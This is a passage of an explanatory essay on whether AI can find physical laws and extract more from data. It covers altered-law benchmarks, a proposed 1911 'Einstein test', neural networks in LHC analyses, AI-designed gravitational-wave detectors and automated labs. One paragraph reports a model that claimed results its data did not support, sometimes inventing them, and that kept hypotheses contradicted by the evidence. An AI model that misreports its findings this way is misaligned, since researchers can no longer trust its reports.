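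More orbits of the same kind would not have helped much. Vafa and colleagues had already used 20 billion pieces of data, but the data left out the planets' pull on one another. Those small pulls make real planets stray from exact ellipses, as astronomers saw with Uranus before they found Neptune, so data that included them would have done more to push the model toward a force law.

### Worlds with altered laws

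Nobody can fairly test whether a language model would discover Newton's law of gravity, because the law appears many times in its training data. Researchers therefore test models on invented laws. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) changes 12 textbook laws into 108 new ones, for example by altering an exponent, and places each in three simulated settings of increasing difficulty, for a total of 324 tasks. For gravity, the model might choose two masses and a distance and be given the force, or it might see only how objects move and have to work out the force.

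*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 118 problems in current research, adds new terms to published formulas, and lets models query a simulator with realistic noise. In a third test, DiscoverPhysics, an AI is given the noisy paths of particles in a world with different physics and must provide both the law and an explanation. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests three smaller recent models on DiscoverPhysics and NewtonBench.

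| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench, all tasks | GPT-5 (2025) | 75.9% |
| NewtonBench, hardest tasks | GPT-5 (2025) | 40.3% |
| NewtonBench, all tasks | Best of the three smaller models (2026) | 66.5%, or 72.1% with help |
| Altered research formulas | GPT-6 (2026) | 42% |
| Altered research formulas | Average of 14 models | 12–13% |
| DiscoverPhysics, first attempt | Best of the three smaller models (2026) | 15.2% with help |

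The "help" is a program that makes the model list its hypotheses, record which observations support or contradict each one, and review the list before it answers. It raised the accuracy of one of the three models, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench from 46.6% to 60.9% with the same limits on experiments. This is direct evidence, though only from a toy world, that better reasoning can get more out of a fixed amount of data.

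In all these tests, the AI can request more measurements within its budget, so many of its failures come from faulty reasoning. Yu and colleagues examined 243 NewtonBench attempts by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In about a quarter, it made claims that its own data did not support, sometimes by misreading or inventing results. In 16%, it identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The program reduced the 16% to under 10%.

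Zheng and colleagues found two other weaknesses in the models of 2025. Even the lowest level of random noise they tried, 0.0001, cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12–16%, and real measurements are usually much noisier. The stronger models also did slightly worse when they could run code. They used it mostly to fit curves, and tended to settle on a good enough formula before considering others.

GPT-6's score of 42% is the most informative result for current models. GPT-6 scored almost as high (39%) on problems whose published formula none of the 14 models could recite, so it was not relying mainly on memory. The average model scored much lower. On a problem about how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the textbook formula, but none found the complete altered law.

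Huang and colleagues also gave the models real data from published research and asked for a better formula than scientists had found. On the problems where no model knew the published formula, GPT-6 beat the best published formula 59% of the time. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people leave information unused in data they already have. But a formula that fits better is not necessarily better science. One model improved its fit to nuclear data by adding a peak that corresponds to nothing in nature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also more scientifically sound in 54% of comparisons, barely better than chance.

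### The Einstein test

Tests with altered physical laws show whether an AI can find a formula when someone has already named the variables, but general relativity required a new idea of what gravity is. To test whether an AI can produce such an idea, Shalyt and colleagues recommend a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which the training data stop in 1911. They cite one early attempt, called Machina Mirabilis, but their survey of AI discoveries still has a question mark in place of an example of a theory like Einstein's.

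A model trained on everything published by 1911 would already have Einstein's equivalence principle and would mainly need to find the mathematics of general relativity. To test whether an AI could come up with the principle on its own, researchers would have to train it only on work published before late 1907.

It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of the test. Scanned editions of old books often have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes list every volume of a journal under the year of its first issue. The people who run the test also know the answer. If they select Mercury's orbit and the equal fall of all bodies for the prompt, from everything that puzzled physicists in 1911, they give the model the kind of help Barta complained about.

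A failure would also be hard to interpret, because so little old text exists. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced a language model for historians, trained on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written before 1913. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. A model trained on so little text may do badly at physics of any kind, whether or not the text contained the evidence for relativity.

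Shalyt and colleagues doubt that current methods lead to theories like Einstein's. They argue that AI has followed the history of physics in reverse. People first learned to predict eclipses from patterns, then found equations such as Kepler's, and finally explained the equations with general principles. Early AI programs such as BACON produced equations, while the best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, produce very accurate predictions without equations. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to what developers choose to build, since prediction gives useful results sooner.

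Shalyt and colleagues think AI can easily produce novel ideas but lacks the judgement to see which strange ones deserve years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make such choices, so models have little to learn this judgement from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts find plausible, but a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting an AI adopt temporary axioms, work out their consequences with algebra software, and revise the axioms whenever they contradict the data or one another.

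The orbit experiment fits their argument well, since that model predicted almost perfectly without the law. But the reversal describes what developers have built more than what AI can do, and GPT-6 writes explicit formulas when asked. People have produced only a handful of theories as deep as general relativity in four centuries, so a few years without one from AI is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Shalyt and colleagues also concede that some subjects, such as protein folding, may have no simple theory.

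### More from the same collisions

Particle physicists already use machine learning to get more out of recorded data. The ATLAS experiment, for example, looked for Higgs bosons that appear briefly with far more than their usual mass. The rate of these events helps physicists work out the Higgs boson's lifetime. An earlier analysis of collisions from 2015 to 2018 had an expected significance of 0.5 standard deviations. In 2024 the team reanalysed the same collisions with neural networks and raised this to 1.3.

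The usual method reduces each collision to one or two numbers and counts how many collisions fall into each range, which throws information away. The new method estimates how probable the whole collision is under each hypothesis. To do this, physicists simulate equal numbers of collisions under hypotheses A and B and train a network to tell them apart. If the network correctly gives a collision the probability s of having come from A, then

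likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B = s ÷ (1 − s)

Bayes' rule uses this ratio. Significance usually grows with the square root of the amount of data, so raising it from 0.5 to 1.3 is equivalent to having about (1.3/0.5)² ≈ 7 times as many collisions. In the earlier speed-up formula, k was about 7 for this measurement.

Better recognition of particles helps too. ATLAS now uses a transformer to identify sprays of particles that come from bottom quarks. It identifies as many as the previous program did, but mislabels sprays from charm quarks 3.5 times less often. Largely because of improvements like this, researchers at the LHC's two biggest experiments have raised their forecasts for detecting pairs of Higgs bosons, which would directly test how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself. In 2019 they expected the upgraded LHC to reach a combined significance of four standard deviations.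 By 2025 they expected more than seven from the same number of collisions, about the same improvement as tripling the data would give.

People still have to supply the hypotheses for these networks, because somebody has to simulate A and B first. Physicists have begun to use AI without that step. Since 2024 the CMS experiment has run a network that was trained to recognize ordinary collisions and marks unusual ones for recording in well under a microsecond. This partly solves the problem that automatic filters discard collisions no theorist has proposed looking for. However, no network can find traces of particles that are too heavy for the LHC to produce and too heavy to noticeably affect its collisions, because the collisions contain no information about them.

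### Detectors that no person had designed

AI can also help physicists build instruments that collect better data. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector designs that their software had found. They started with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts, each with adjustable settings. The software could turn this grid into an enormous variety of detectors by changing the settings, because setting a mirror to reflect nothing effectively removes it. It used known physics to calculate the noise in each detector and kept adjusting the settings to reduce it.

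Nobody has built any of these detectors yet, but in simulations the best designs outperformed the planned upgrade that the team used for comparison. For some kinds of signal, they could search up to 50 times the volume of space, detecting events about 3.7 times farther away. If such events are spread evenly through space, the new detector would record about as many in a week as the upgrade would in a year.

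Some of the designs were hard to understand, and Adhikari's group took months to work out why one of them added a three-kilometre ring for the light to circulate in before it left the detector. The ring reduced quantum noise in a way that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if it had used the idea from the start. Because the volume a detector can search grows with the cube of its range, LIGO would have made roughly a third to a half more detections.

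Google DeepMind and LIGO physicists have already tested a different improvement on a working detector. LIGO has to hold its mirrors extremely still, but the control system that does this also shakes them slightly, which adds noise. A controller trained by trial and error in simulation reduced this noise by a factor of 30 to 100 in the most troublesome part of the system at LIGO's Louisiana site.

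The software worked out consequences of known optics and mechanics, without needing new laws of physics. Physicists could use the results to learn things they couldn't have calculated. An AI that is good at derivation can therefore ease a shortage of data, as long as someone builds what it designs.

### Laboratories built around a model

Several companies are investing in laboratories for AI. Periodic Labs, founded by former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories. Better superconductors are among its first goals. Its founders argue that AI has nearly used up the text on the internet and that experiments can supply new data, including failed results that scientists seldom publish. Lila Sciences has raised more than $500 million for what it calls AI science factories. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated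 materials laboratory in Britain.

The American government has a similar plan, the Genesis Mission, which Jeannot (2026) describes in *The Industrialization of Research*. This Department of Energy programme connects AI systems to the national laboratories' supercomputers. AI agents would propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and choose what to do next. The stated aim is to double scientific productivity within ten years, which is far less than Yudkowsky would expect from a superintelligence.

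These companies are working on materials, where physicists have known the basic equation since 1926, and they still expect to need thousands of experiments. If they thought reasoning alone was enough, they could spend all their money on computers. Their plans are better evidence about the AI of the next few years than about a superintelligence, and they also have commercial reasons to run experiments, since nobody can sell a superconductor without making it. Even so, people with a strong financial interest in what AI can do have decided that measurements are scarce enough to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

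More measurements won't help if the AI misinterprets them. Jeannot warns that errors can compound when the same automated system designs the experiments and judges the results. Something like this happened in 2023 at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues then re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as planned, but the software had misinterpreted the data. In about two-thirds of the supposed successes, the lab had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed.
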